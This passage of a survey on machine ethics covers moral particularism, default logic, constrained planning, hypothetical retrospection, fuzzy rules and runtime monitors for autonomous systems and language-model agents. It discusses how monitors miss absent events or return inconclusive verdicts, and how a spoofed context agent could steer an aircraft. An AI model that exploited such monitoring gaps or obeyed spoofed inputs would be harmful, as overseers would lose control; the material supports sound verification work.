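The obvious reply to the third premise is to write the exceptions into the principle, as in "keep your promises, unless you promised something immoral, unless someone forced you to promise, and so on". Dancy objects that this process "has no obvious stopping point". Even if we eventually ran out of counterexamples, the resulting long principle would guarantee that a reason exists, but would not itself be a reason. For example, a promise may give you a reason to keep it only if nobody forced you to make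 it, but the fact that nobody forced you is not a further reason to keep it.

The second objection matters to a philosopher who wants to explain why an act is right, but much less to someone writing a specification. A model checker requires a statement of when the drone must sound its alarm, and the designers would want a reliable guarantee. The objection about stopping is more serious for them, because they have to stop somewhere before they can build the drone.

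### The generalist reply

Generalists can accept the first premise and reject the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports their reply that reasons may vary from case to case in a way we can still write down. Suppose pleasure is good except when it is malicious. The value of pleasure then depends on the case, as holism requires, but one principle with one exception covers every case. Dancy answers that if such principles existed, they would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists reply that this depends on what goodness is, because the principle is no accident if being good simply *is* being a non-malicious pleasure.

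Generalists also argue that wise people often judge new situations correctly, which is hard to explain unless a finite number of considerations and defeaters work together in regular ways. Critics respond that wisdom may be a skill that works widely but fails in completely new circumstances. This could also plausibly describe the skill of an expert who writes rules for drones.

The philosopher Richard Holton takes a position in between. He argues that principles explain every moral truth, but that no finite set of principles explains all of them. On his view, a principle such as "lying is wrong" contains a hidden clause, "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides it in the given case. A person may be able to judge whether this clause holds, but a program could only check that none of its listed exceptions applies, which again relies on the closed-world assumption.

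For a machine, the dispute is more about what it can represent than about how many rules it has. Most philosophers on both sides accept that two cases can differ morally only if they also differ in some non-moral respect. A model that FDR can check has finitely many measures, each with finitely many values, so designers could in principle write a verdict for every combination, as in the table for the drone's alarm. Such a table covers every exception that the drone's measures can express, but it fails if two situations with the same measurements need different verdicts.

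In one of the drone's sample rules, a nearby person is the reason to sound the alarm, because people should know that the drone is filming them. In the rule with two defeaters, a nearby person is a reason *not* to sound it. Both rules make sense if the first is about a bystander and the second about a firefighter, but the drone has only one measure, personNearby, for both. The designers could add a measure that distinguishes bystanders from firefighters.

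If generalism is right, the vocabulary may eventually need no more additions, although the designers would have no way of knowing when they had reached that point, whereas under particularism there may always be another distinction to add. A particularist could still use a model checker to test agreed verdicts on particular cases, such as the unconscious person on the floor, but would not assume that those verdicts apply to cases that merely look the same to the robot.

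### Reasons as defaults

Horty's 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults* gives a formal account of how reasons change. A *default* is a rule that supports its conclusion unless something interferes. Getir Yaman and colleagues cite the book as a basis for how their language handles exceptions.

Three general rules are enough to reproduce Dancy's drug example:

- If something looks red, conclude that it is red.
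- If something looks red and you have taken the drug, conclude that it is blue.
- If you have taken the drug, set the first rule aside.

Without the drug, only the first rule applies, and the conclusion is "red". With the drug, the third rule removes the first from consideration, and the second gives "blue". On Horty's account, a feature is a reason only if it triggers a default that is still under consideration. Looking red is therefore no longer any reason to believe that the thing is red, as Dancy describes. Since fixed rules produce this reversal, the holism of reasons does not by itself show that we can do without principles. However, the example does not prove that anyone can write all the rules, because whoever wrote these had to know about the drug.

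SLEEC rules put their exceptions in a fixed order, whereas defaults are separate rules that can conflict. Designers can give some defaults priority over others, and further defaults can determine those priorities. If two conflicting defaults have no priority between them, the theory can have more than one *extension*. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons as Defaults* describes an extension as a set of conclusions that satisfies as many defaults as it consistently can. Horty develops two logics for such conflicts. When defaults support two incompatible actions, the agent ought to do each of them under the first logic, and ought to do one or the other under the second. For a guarantee, a designer can require a property to hold in every extension, much as a property can hold for every acceptable plan.

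In ordinary logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, but adding a default rule can. From the drone's basic rule alone, one can prove that it must sound the alarm whenever the camera starts. This no longer follows after the designers add "unless a person is nearby". After they add the temperature clause, one can no longer prove that the drone must go home whenever a person is nearby. Each new exception may undo results that depended on the old rule, so the designers have to check those results again.

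## Planning under uncertainty about outcomes and moral theories

The SLEEC tools check an existing design against rules, and if the design breaks a rule, somebody has to change the design or the rule. Other researchers start from the ethical requirement and compute behaviour that meets it. Their models also include probabilities, which ETHAN's ranking and the drone's rules leave out.

### From plans to policies

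If one action in a plan fails, the rest may be useless. A policy gives an action for every state, so it covers every failure in the model. The usual model for computing a policy is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

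A simple model of the hospital robot that finds a person in its way has two states, "blocked" and "delivered". Suppose that asking the person to move clears the way within a minute with probability 0.5, and sounding the horn does so with probability 0.9. The robot loses one point per minute. If it always asks, its average delay T satisfies T = 1 + 0.5T, because it spends a minute and then has a 50% chance of still being blocked, so T is two minutes. For the horn, T = 1 + 0.1T, so T is 1.11 minutes. The policy with the highest reward is therefore to sound the horn whenever the robot is blocked.

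Suppose the hospital accepts at most one horn blast for every two deliveries, on average. Let *a* be the average number of times the robot asks per delivery, and *h* the average number of times it sounds its horn. Each delivery needs exactly one success, so 0.5*a* + 0.9*h* = 1. With *h* at its limit of 0.5, *a* is 1.1, and the average delay is 1.6 minutes.

| Limit on the horn | Best policy when blocked | Average delay |
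|---|---|---|
| none | always sound the horn | 1.11 minutes |
| 0.5 blasts per delivery on average | sound the horn with probability 31%, otherwise ask | 1.6 minutes |
| never | always ask | 2 minutes |

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must follow ranked moral norms, describes the standard aim as finding the highest-reward policy that stays within the limits.

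### Keeping ethics out of the reward

A designer might try to get the middle policy by deducting *c* points for each blast. The robot then loses 1.11(1 + *c*) points on average if it always sounds the horn and 2 if it always asks. The best policy is to sound the horn every time if *c* is below 0.8 and never if *c* is above 0.8.

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, object to this kind of penalty because small changes to a reward can greatly change behaviour. They also object that a single number has to convert unlike things, such as minutes and broken duties, into one another. They therefore state the problem in two parts: find the policy π that maximises V(π), the expected reward for the task, subject to ρ(π), a moral principle that each policy either satisfies or does not. They give simplified versions of three ethical theories:

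- *Divine command theory*: there is a set of forbidden states, and the probability of entering any of them must be zero.
- *Prima facie duties*, after Ross: neglecting a duty in a given state incurs a penalty, and the expected total penalty must not exceed a tolerance τ.
- *Virtue ethics*: in each state, the policy must choose an action that a moral exemplar took in that state.

The horn limit has the second form, with a penalty of 1 per blast and a tolerance of 0.5. All three constraints are linear in quantities like *a* and *h*, so ordinary linear programming can find the best policy. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* does something similar for obligations written in deontic logic, which the usual methods for constrained processes were not designed to enforce.

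Svegliato and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that could drive at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it. Without a moral principle, the car took the shortest route at the highest speed. Task performance depended on driving time, and the table shows how much worse the best permitted policy performed on each of three trips. The team calls this loss the *price of morality*.

| Theory | Requirement | Cost on each trip |
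|---|---|---|
| Divine command | never speed | 15%, 15%, 20% |
| Divine command | never speed, and slow down where there are many pedestrians | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance of 3 | 16%, 17%, 24% |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance of 9 | 8%, 7%, 19% |
| Virtue ethics | copy a cautious driver | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Virtue ethics | also avoid highways and busy places | 41%, 94%, 30% |

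The first row is the cost of obeying the speed limit. The second and fifth rows are identical because under both requirements the fastest permitted speed is the limit when there are few pedestrians and below the limit when there are many. The choice of theory did not change the cost in those two rows, whereas adding places to avoid raised the cost of the second trip from 22% to 94%.

Seven experts in planning and robotics also tried to make the car obey a requirement in two ways, by changing its reward and by setting up duties with a tolerance. Under the requirement, the car could break a lesser rule at most once per trip on average, and could never speed among many pedestrians. With the duties, every expert's policy met the requirement and was as fast as the requirement allowed. Most of the policies based on a changed reward either broke the requirement or were slower than necessary. Setting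 up the duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the reward. However, the requirement was already a limit on an average, which suited the method based on duties.

All the successful policies broke the lesser rule exactly once on average. An optimiser will use up a tolerance whenever doing so saves time, so designers should set it at a level they would accept on every trip. Even then, the tolerance limits only the average, and under the robot's middle policy about 2% of deliveries would involve two or more blasts. But the ban on forbidden states holds on every run of the model.

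### Theories that need other people

Some ethical theories depend on how an action affects others, so the planner needs a model of them too. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, call the agents whose welfare counts the *moral community*. They add three principles, each with a tolerance τ:

- *Act utilitarianism*: each action must bring the community's expected total welfare within τ of the highest available.
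- *The Golden Rule*: no action may reduce any member's expected welfare by more than τ.
- *The veil of ignorance*, after John Rawls: the agent's expected welfare may differ by at most τ from that of anyone whose position is the same except for certain hidden facts, such as who has right of way.

In the test scenario, two lanes of traffic merge into one. A car with right of way can let another car in or drive on. Without a moral principle, it always drives on.

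| Principle | Low tolerance | High tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | always lets others in (below 1.8) | always drives on (3.8 and above) |
| Golden Rule | depends on the state (below 0.48) | always drives on (0.48 and above) |
| Golden Rule, with an added risk of accidents | no permitted policy (below 0.5) | always drives on (0.5 and above) |
| Veil of ignorance over lanes | no permitted policy (below 1.69) | always drives on (1.69 and above) |

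Between 1.8 and 3.8, the utilitarian car's choice depends on the state. The last two rows have no such middle range, at least for policies that don't choose at random. In those rows, a slight increase in tolerance takes the designer from having no permitted policy to having the same policy as with no principle at all.

Nashed and colleagues consider it useful that a problem can have no solution, because developers must then ask whether an autonomous system is appropriate. This makes sense during design, but an aircraft already running out of fuel needs a least bad option, as ETHAN's designers recognised.

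### Judging a choice from each of its outcomes

A good decision can turn out badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor cannot tell which. The doctor should prescribe A, although one of the other drugs is certain to be better. If partial relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, A has an expected utility of 90, while B and C each have an expected utility of 0.

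Expected utility gives the right answer here, but it requires a single scale for everything that matters. If an injury has a utility of −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) explains a different problem with absolute rules. A ban on any chance of breaking a rule would forbid far too much. The ban could instead cover only actions whose chance of breaking the rule exceeds some threshold, but if the threshold rises with the benefits, the rule starts to turn into utilitarianism.

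*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) builds on *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The agent imagines that each possible outcome has already happened and asks whether its choice was defensible, given what it knew when it chose. A 2023 version judged single actions, and the 2025 paper extends it to policies.

In this version, an outcome of one policy *attacks* an outcome of another, under a given moral theory, if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

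1. Is the first outcome better according to the theory?
2. Was the first policy also expected to do better according to the theory?

Because of the second question, a sensible choice can't be criticized for bad luck alone. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the probability that it ends in an outcome under attack, summed over the theories. The procedure selects a policy with the lowest total.

Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with a company that can either make a beauty product for certain or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If the beauty product is worth 1, the new drug 100 and failed research 0, the research has an expected value of 50.

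| Possible attack | Better outcome? | Better expectation? | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug on beauty product | yes, 100 to 1 | yes, 50 to 1 | yes |
| Beauty product on failed research | yes, 1 to 0 | no, 1 to 50 | no |

The beauty product's only outcome is under attack, so its non-acceptability is 1. The research has a non-acceptability of 0, so the company should choose it. If the research fails, the company can still defend its choice because the research had a good chance of saving lives.

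Maximizing expected utility would have led to the same choice. When the only theory is utilitarian, nothing can attack the policy with the highest expected utility, because no other policy has a better expectation. Every policy with a lower expectation has at least one outcome under attack, since its worst outcome must be worse than the top policy's best one. The procedure can therefore lead to a different choice from expected utility only when it includes another theory.

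### Stealing insulin

The 2025 paper's main example has two theories. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will receive more in two hours. His neighbour Carla has some, but Hal has no permission to take it. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving is 0.4², or 16%. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

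With a utility of −10 for each death, taking the insulin has an expected utility of −5, compared with −8.4 for waiting. The second theory is an absolute ban on stealing. Suppose the two theories have equal priority:

- On utilitarian grounds, taking the insulin attacks the outcomes in which Hal waits and dies. They have a total probability of 0.84.
- Under the ban, waiting attacks every outcome of taking the insulin. They have a total probability of 1.

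The procedure therefore tells Hal to wait. (The printed formula counts each attacking outcome separately, which would raise the score for taking the insulin to 3. The worked example counts each theory once, which fits the definition of non-acceptability as a probability.)

A weakness of the procedure is that it uses utilities only to decide which outcomes and policies are better, not by how much. The scores would still be 0.84 and 1 if a million people depended on the insulin as Hal does. When one policy is certain to break an absolute rule and the only alternative keeps it, a utilitarian theory of equal priority cannot outweigh the rule, however high the stakes. Designers can give utilitarianism a higher priority, which blocks the ban's attacks, so the procedure selects taking the insulin. But the ban can then affect the choice only if the expected utilities are equal.

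### The planning algorithm and its tests

Computing such a policy takes two stages. The first finds all the undominated policies, those for which no other policy does at least as well on every theory and better on at least one. The search starts from the initial state and follows only actions that still look promising, based on estimates of how well a policy could do on each theory from there on. The second stage lists every possible history of each remaining policy, works out the attacks, and picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

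The planner can also include an ordinary goal and a budget. The budget removes policies whose expected cost is too high. Without it, a system that manages a company's investments might keep giving to charity until the company was bankrupt. Actions can depend on the time as well as the state, so the system can give for a while and then return to its goal. Unlike the constrained car, the planner never chooses at random, because Kolker and colleagues consider randomness arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

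The planner was tested on a longer version of Hal's problem, with 286 combinations of state and time. New insulin arrives after 200 minutes, and Hal chooses an action every ten minutes. He may be arrested on the way to Carla's house, and if he gets there, he can leave money to compensate her. Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare are treated as separate moral theories.

| Theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability |
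|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal priority | take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | take the insulin | 0 |
| Both equally, with a ban on stealing | take the insulin | 0.237 |

This time, adding the ban did not change the choice, probably because Hal often died or failed to reach the insulin, so fewer outcomes involved theft. Kolker and colleagues also tried a theory that permits stealing with compensation. Hal then left the larger of two sums, and non-acceptability was 0.147. They present this as a partial recovery from 0.237, but that test also gave Carla's welfare a lower priority, so compensation may not explain the improvement.

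Each test took between 43.6 and 59.2 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop. These times are a poor guide to larger problems, because the search had to examine at least 243 of the 286 combinations and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the problem. Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. Their version judges each history only from its end, whereas Hansson's procedure also judges it from moments along the way.

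### Degrees of risk

ETHAN's planner labels a landing with the concerns it might violate, so a slight risk to people counts the same as a serious one. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. These degrees are not probabilities, since "The patient's condition is severe" may be true to degree 0.8 even when the doctors know exactly how ill the patient is.

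In one example, a patient refuses medicine from a care robot. The robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10, converts these ratings into degrees, and applies rules that experts wrote by hand.

| Severity | Good mental condition | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low risk | low risk | low risk |
| Medium | low risk | medium risk | high risk |
| High | medium risk | high risk | high risk |

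The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again at once if it is high. Dyoub and Lisi translated the rules into a Petri net, searched its reachable states, and found no missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules.

They then compared the rules with a reference model they had discussed with experts and found that the robot ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. After adding these, they ran two numerical tests. In the first, the illness was severe to degree 0.9 and the patient's mental condition was bad to degree 0.8. The robot multiplies the lower degree by 0.9, the experts' confidence in the rule, so the risk is high to degree 0.72, just above the required 0.7.

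The second test required "try again later" to reach 0.7, but the result was 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the model still contains errors, but they left the last rule's confidence of 0.8 out of their calculation. Including it would reduce the result to 0.51. Even if every input were fully true, two rules with a confidence of 0.8 could give at most 0.64, so the test would fail for every patient. The fault may lie in the confidence values or the threshold rather than in the medical advice.

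The rules also omit the patient's right to refuse. Dyoub and Lisi describe the dilemma as a conflict between that right and the patient's health, but the robot calculates only the risk of physical harm.

### Wrong probabilities and missing states

A planner that uses a Markov decision process also needs someone to supply the probabilities. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, compute policies that must perform well across a set of such processes. For the hospital robot, the set might cover every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 that asking succeeds, which would put the average delay anywhere from 1.4 to 3.3 minutes. A designer could then look for a policy that stays within the limit on the horn across all these probabilities.

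This protects against wrong numbers but not against missing states. The two-state model does not include the robot's location, so the fastest policy sounds the horn outside an operating theatre just as it does elsewhere. Changing the probabilities cannot make the policy depend on where the robot is.

Nashed and colleagues regard such omissions as approximations that deserve more scrutiny than they get. Their example is a meal planner that finds the most nutritious diet but ignores allergies, religion and cost. The diet is optimal within the model, but users will still notice what is missing. Svegliato and colleagues want developers to document the limits of a system's ethical requirements. If a car takes account of pedestrians but not wildlife, its owner should be able to find that in the manual.

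## Checking ethical behaviour while the system runs

If a car ignores wildlife, someone has to notice when there are deer on the road, even if the manual warns the owner about this limit. A *runtime monitor* is a program that can do some of this work. It follows a system's events as they happen and reports any that break a stated condition. Unlike a model checker, it can't search every possible run, but it follows the run that actually takes place, including events that the designers assumed would never occur.

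### A monitor made from the environment model

In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) prove a component correct under assumptions about its environment before deployment, then monitor those assumptions afterwards, because developers cannot confirm them until they know what the environment is. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) do the same for a BDI agent by generating the environment model and the monitor from the same description.

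Their example is the cruise control whose proof became faster when the team restricted its inputs. In 2021, Ferrando and colleagues added a language for writing such restrictions in something close to English. It has three kinds of constraint:

- *when*: the agent can have one belief only while it has, or lacks, another;
- *before*: one belief or action must come before another belief;
- *cause*: an action must produce a certain belief.

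For the cruise control, they wrote two:

```
when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe
car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit
```

A compiler turns these lines into a *trace expression*, a formula that describes every sequence of events the designers consider possible. A second program builds the environment model from the 16 combinations of the four inputs, discarding the four in which the driver accelerates when it is unsafe. It also excludes "at the speed limit" until the driver has accelerated at least once. In this version, the constraints reduced the proof from 7,378 states to 2,947, and its running time from about 12 minutes to four and a half minutes.

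The monitor uses the same expression to test real events. Each time the sensors add or remove a belief, it looks for a step in the expression that allows the change. For the first constraint, it works like this:

| Current state | Events that change the state | Event that raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe, driver not accelerating | conditions become safe | driver accelerates |
| safe, driver not accelerating | driver accelerates, or conditions become unsafe | none |
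| safe, driver accelerating | driver stops accelerating | conditions become unsafe |

The team tried the monitor on the version of the program that no longer overrides the driver. In a motorway simulator, they could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor logged the violation as the car accelerated. The monitor took about half a millisecond per event, and this did not increase over longer runs.

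The second constraint looks like a mistake. Cruise control is meant to bring the car to the speed limit without the driver's help, and this program accelerates on its own only if the driver is not accelerating. If the car reached the limit before the driver had touched the pedal, the monitor would raise an alarm although nothing had gone wrong. The proof also leaves out such runs. In 2018 the team wanted a weaker constraint, that the car must have accelerated, and the newer language can express it. Such errors are a good reason to run the monitor during testing, when the designers can still correct the assumption, generate a new model and repeat the proof.

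Another difference is that the model supplies all four inputs at once, whereas the monitor receives changes one at a time. Suppose conditions become unsafe just as the driver lifts their foot. The model allows this step, but the monitor raises an alarm if it receives the change in conditions first. Sokolsky and colleagues had a related problem, because the library that reads a program's input can change the input's format. They added a second proof before deployment to ensure that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations.

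### Events that never come

AJPF ran out of memory when checking a simulated Mars rover with eight inputs and no constraints. Adding nine constraints allowed it to complete a proof in 51 seconds. One of these was that the command to open the rover's mast causes the belief that the mast is open.

Ferrando and colleagues then made the mast fail. The belief that the monitor was checking for never arrived, but the monitor raised the alarm only when the rover issued its next command, to turn right. If the rover had issued no further commands, the monitor would not have raised an alarm.

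A monitor can't tell a missing event from a late one, because it has only the beginning of the run. Some logics designed for monitoring therefore have a third truth value, *inconclusive*, alongside true and false. What a monitor can report depends on the form of the property:

| Property | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| always p | no | yes, once p is false |
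| eventually p | yes, once p is true | no |
| whenever p, eventually q | no | no |
| whenever p, q within 30 seconds | no | yes, after 30 seconds |

The property that AJPF proved about fires in the smart home has the third form. The house could burn for an hour without the system evacuating anyone, and a monitor for this property would still report "inconclusive". A property that is useful in a proof may therefore need a deadline, like those in SLEEC rules, before anyone can monitor it.

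The alarm is also more useful if it identifies the assumption that failed. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a monitor that examines a robot's outputs and its inputs before and after a step. A solver then returns the assumptions that the step violated.

### Monitoring the assumptions of an ethical proof

The method works less well for the ethical proofs than for the cruise control. When AJPF checked JUNO, the environment model allowed every combination of the declared facts in every order, so a monitor generated from that model would never raise an alarm. The governor on the humanoid robot is a better candidate for monitoring. Its three-task proofs assumed that the verdicts on tasks never form a cycle, and a monitor could easily test that assumption each time the governor compares tasks.

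Designers could also monitor the premises that connect ETHAN's proof to a real flight. A monitor could check a constraint such as "when the aircraft believes there is an intruder, it does not believe fuel is low" and raise an alarm if the two contexts overlapped. To test the planner's labels, it could compare the violations predicted for each plan with those that occurred. This comparison would come too late to affect that landing, but it might reveal a planner that repeatedly fails to account for people.

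Neither monitor would detect the flood, because ETHAN has no input for floods. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) quotes the view that specifying what to monitor is "the biggest bottleneck" to using monitors successfully. The designers have to think of a condition before they can monitor it.

A broader kind of monitoring covers the machine as well as its surroundings. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a system keep checking whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it. The system would have a *safety model*, taken from the certification documents, and a *self model* that describes how each of its parts should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty, stop relying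 on it and tell the operator. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is harder to detect. The system only detects that it has left the conditions it was certified for, or is about to, and despite the paper's title it does not certify itself for new ones.

This kind of checking can find faults that don't show up in simulation. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a spacecraft that grasps debris, with 20 requirements such as where to grip and how hard. The monitors detected faults that the team had injected, and tests on real hardware showed that the equipment could not meet some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

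### Checking again when the settings change

Sometimes the system's ethical settings change while its surroundings stay the same. Dennis and Fisher imagine a system that learns its users' values over time and stores them as explicit rules or rankings. They suggest it could re-verify its ethics against standard scenarios as it runs, and flag any preferences that seem contrary to standard ethics.

Suppose the smart home uses its utilitarian reasoner and learns the utility of having the lights on. The residents keep switching them off, so over several months the house lowers this utility from −1 to −12. Safety is still worth 10. One standard scenario is a fire after dark, when people can get out only if the lights are on:

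| Option in a fire after dark | Total with the original setting | Total with the learned setting |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | −1 | −12 |
| Attempt an evacuation in the dark | 0 | 0 |
| Turn on the lights and evacuate | 9 | −2 |

With the learned setting, the house no longer gets anyone out. This happens once the utility of the lights falls below −10, and the residents would not notice the change in daily life. Checking this one scenario would reveal it, provided the house runs the check before the new setting takes effect.

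Such a check takes little computation because the reasoner only has to compare four options. A full proof may take much more. The governor's three-task proofs each took days, which is too long to repeat whenever a robot learns something. A practical compromise would be to run the scenarios immediately, keep the old settings if any scenario fails, and leave the full proof to the manufacturer.

The weak point is the word "standard". A fire is an easy case, but many preferences that look odd are legitimate. A resident with migraines may really find bright light that unpleasant. The setting is then right for ordinary evenings and wrong only in a fire, so the remedy is to add a fire context rather than change the resident's values. A failed scenario therefore indicates that somebody should review the settings, but not which ones to change. The scenarios also can't test contexts that nobody has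 described.

### Asking the new context

Dennis and colleagues' 2013 paper proposed a way to handle contexts that nobody has described, but left it to future work. Each context would have its own software agent. When an aircraft entered an unknown context, it would send that agent its formal concerns, such as "do not harm people", and the agent would reply with the outcomes that would count as breaching them there. The aircraft wouldn't send its ranking, so it could keep its priorities private and still make the choice itself.

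Suppose the flooded town's emergency service runs such an agent, which replies that blocking the evacuation road would harm people. ETHAN then has a concern that its designers never wrote, and it must rank that concern. The obvious choice is to rank it with harm to people, the highest of the four formal concerns. In the fuel emergency, this has the right effect at first. Landing on the road is now worse than landing in the field with power lines, so the aircraft lands in the field.

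If that field is unavailable, the aircraft has to choose between the evacuation road and the field with people in it. Each landing now violates one concern of the highest rank. Landing on the road also risks damaging critical infrastructure, which breaks the tie, so the aircraft lands in the field with people. That may be the wrong choice, since a blocked road might only delay an evacuation. The context agent has supplied a new concern without specifying how serious it is compared with the others.

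The proposal also depends on a shared understanding of the formal concerns, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge. If the town's agent counts noise as harm and the aircraft's designers had only injuries in mind, the reply will rule out nearly everything. The reply must also be in terms that the aircraft's planner can use, such as the coordinates of the road. And the aircraft has to know that it has entered a new context, but it has no input that tells it so. A context agent could solve this by announcing itself to every aircraft that enters its area. The aircraft would then have to decide which agents to trust, because anyone who could imitate the town's agent could steer the aircraft by declaring every landing but one harmful.

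Much of ETHAN's proof would still hold. AJPF has already tried every combination of violated concerns, and the designers could have it try every possible reply from the context agent too, to prove that the aircraft picks the least unethical plan whatever the reply is. The proof would then depend on the replies being true, as the original proof depends on the planner's labels being true.

### Negotiating within fixed limits

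A context agent gives one answer, but people in the same place may want different things. Autili and colleagues propose that systems negotiate ethical preferences while they run, within the fixed limits that law and safety impose. They present this as a research agenda and do not yet offer a concrete solution.

In one example, an environmental drone balances data quality against privacy and wildlife protection by adjusting its flight path, its sensors and the amount of data it collects. Some conflicts among these aims appear only later, such as when a village holds a festival or the animals enter a sensitive season. The drone would have to detect the conflict, look for a compromise among the operators, residents and conservation agencies, and record why it chose that compromise.

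Autili and colleagues explain why existing methods of automated negotiation are not enough. Most of these methods deal with prices or the division of resources, where each party can express what it wants as a number, but privacy and the peace of a seal colony cannot be measured in a common unit. The negotiation itself also raises ethical questions, such as who takes part, how much they must reveal, and who speaks for those who are affected but absent. A system that learns from feedback could reward whoever complains most, and Autili and colleagues ask how it can update its preferences without allowing manipulation.

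Nobody can prove in advance what the parties will agree, but designers could prove properties of the procedure. Two seem worth checking:

- every route that the parties agree on is lawful and safe;
- no other lawful and safe route is better for all of them.

The second would rule out the bad result that the villagers and the wardens could reach by taking turns. A model checker can treat the parties' rankings as inputs and try them all. Four routes can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, which gives 576 combinations for two parties and 13,824 for three. With five routes, three parties have 1,728,000. Exhaustive checking would therefore suit a few parties choosing among a few routes, but not a whole district.

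A drone in the air also can't wait indefinitely for an agreement. Autili and colleagues list convergence among the open problems. Until someone solves it, the designers must decide what the drone does if its battery runs low during the negotiation, and whoever benefits from that default has less reason to compromise.

### Agents that work in ordinary language

The agents described so far receive declared inputs, such as "fire" or "obstacle". An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, may instead receive an email, a web page or a complaint. People can describe the same emergency in countless ways, so no list of 2ⁿ combinations covers them. The agent's actions are easier to list because it usually acts through a fixed set of tools, such as tools for sending messages or placing orders. Formal checks therefore tend to concentrate on the tools.

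*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical monitor for business AI agents. The monitor adds each event to a tamper-evident record and checks every safety property against the record so far. If a property is false, the monitor pauses the agent, reverses the action or calls a person. If the result is inconclusive, it increases a counter for that property, so that designers can act when an agent keeps postponing a promised action.

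This design intervenes only after it observes an event, which is too late for some events. *Agents as Software* (2026) distinguishes violations that an agent can still repair from those past a point of no return. For example, an agent can replace old data it relied on or ask for a confirmation it skipped, but it cannot recall an email, restore deleted files or make a disclosed secret private again. The paper recommends repair or a new plan for repairable violations. For the rest, the monitor can only stop the agent, restart it or pass the matter to a person. Irreversible actions therefore have to be checked beforehand, even if this slows the agent down.

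*Agents as Software* treats repeated failures as evidence that the specification is incomplete. Developers can extract candidate rules from records of past runs and add those that pass human review to the agent's instructions, monitors and tests. This is one of the few methods that can add a missing distinction to the vocabulary without anyone foreseeing it, but the agent has to fail first.

### Formal Raising

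A monitor can enforce a single rule such as "ask before you delete anything", but many ethical choices involve several requirements that conflict. *Formal Raising*, by Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump, proposes a small program that compares an agent's possible actions in such cases. The name comes from *model raising*, a proposal to teach a language model values from the start of training instead of correcting it afterwards. Drechsler and Plump want to use explicit, checkable properties both in that training and in each later decision.

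Every property has a priority, and some properties are also marked as strict. The program compares two actions as follows:

1. If only one of them violates a strict property, it rejects that action.
2. Otherwise, it starts at the highest priority and counts the properties at that level that each action violates.
3. If the counts differ, the action with fewer violations wins. If not, it moves to the next level down.
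4. If the counts are equal at every level, it reports that the case is undecided.

In one example, an attacker asks an assistant where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger that person's life (priority 100), while lying would violate only truthfulness (priority 50), so the program chooses the lie at the first level. The priority order is almost the same as the one ETHAN uses for emergency landings.

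The exception in "do not lie, unless a life is at stake" results from the comparison, so the designers don't have to write it out in nested "unless" clauses, as in SLEEC rules. The program still records the lie as a violation. But the designers have to accept a fixed order of properties for all cases, to which Ross's objection applies. Preventing serious harm (90) always takes priority over privacy (40), however slight the improvement in safety and however sensitive the secret. Drechsler and Plump concede that a single complete order may be too rigid.

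Marking a property as strict in effect places it above every property that is not. The paper's example of a strict property is non-discrimination, tested against an action that discriminates to avoid a minor inconvenience. But the protection of life is not strict in the paper's table of properties. If a rescue system could save some people only by using a discriminatory criterion to choose among them, the program would reject that plan and let everyone die.

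### When the program reports that it cannot decide

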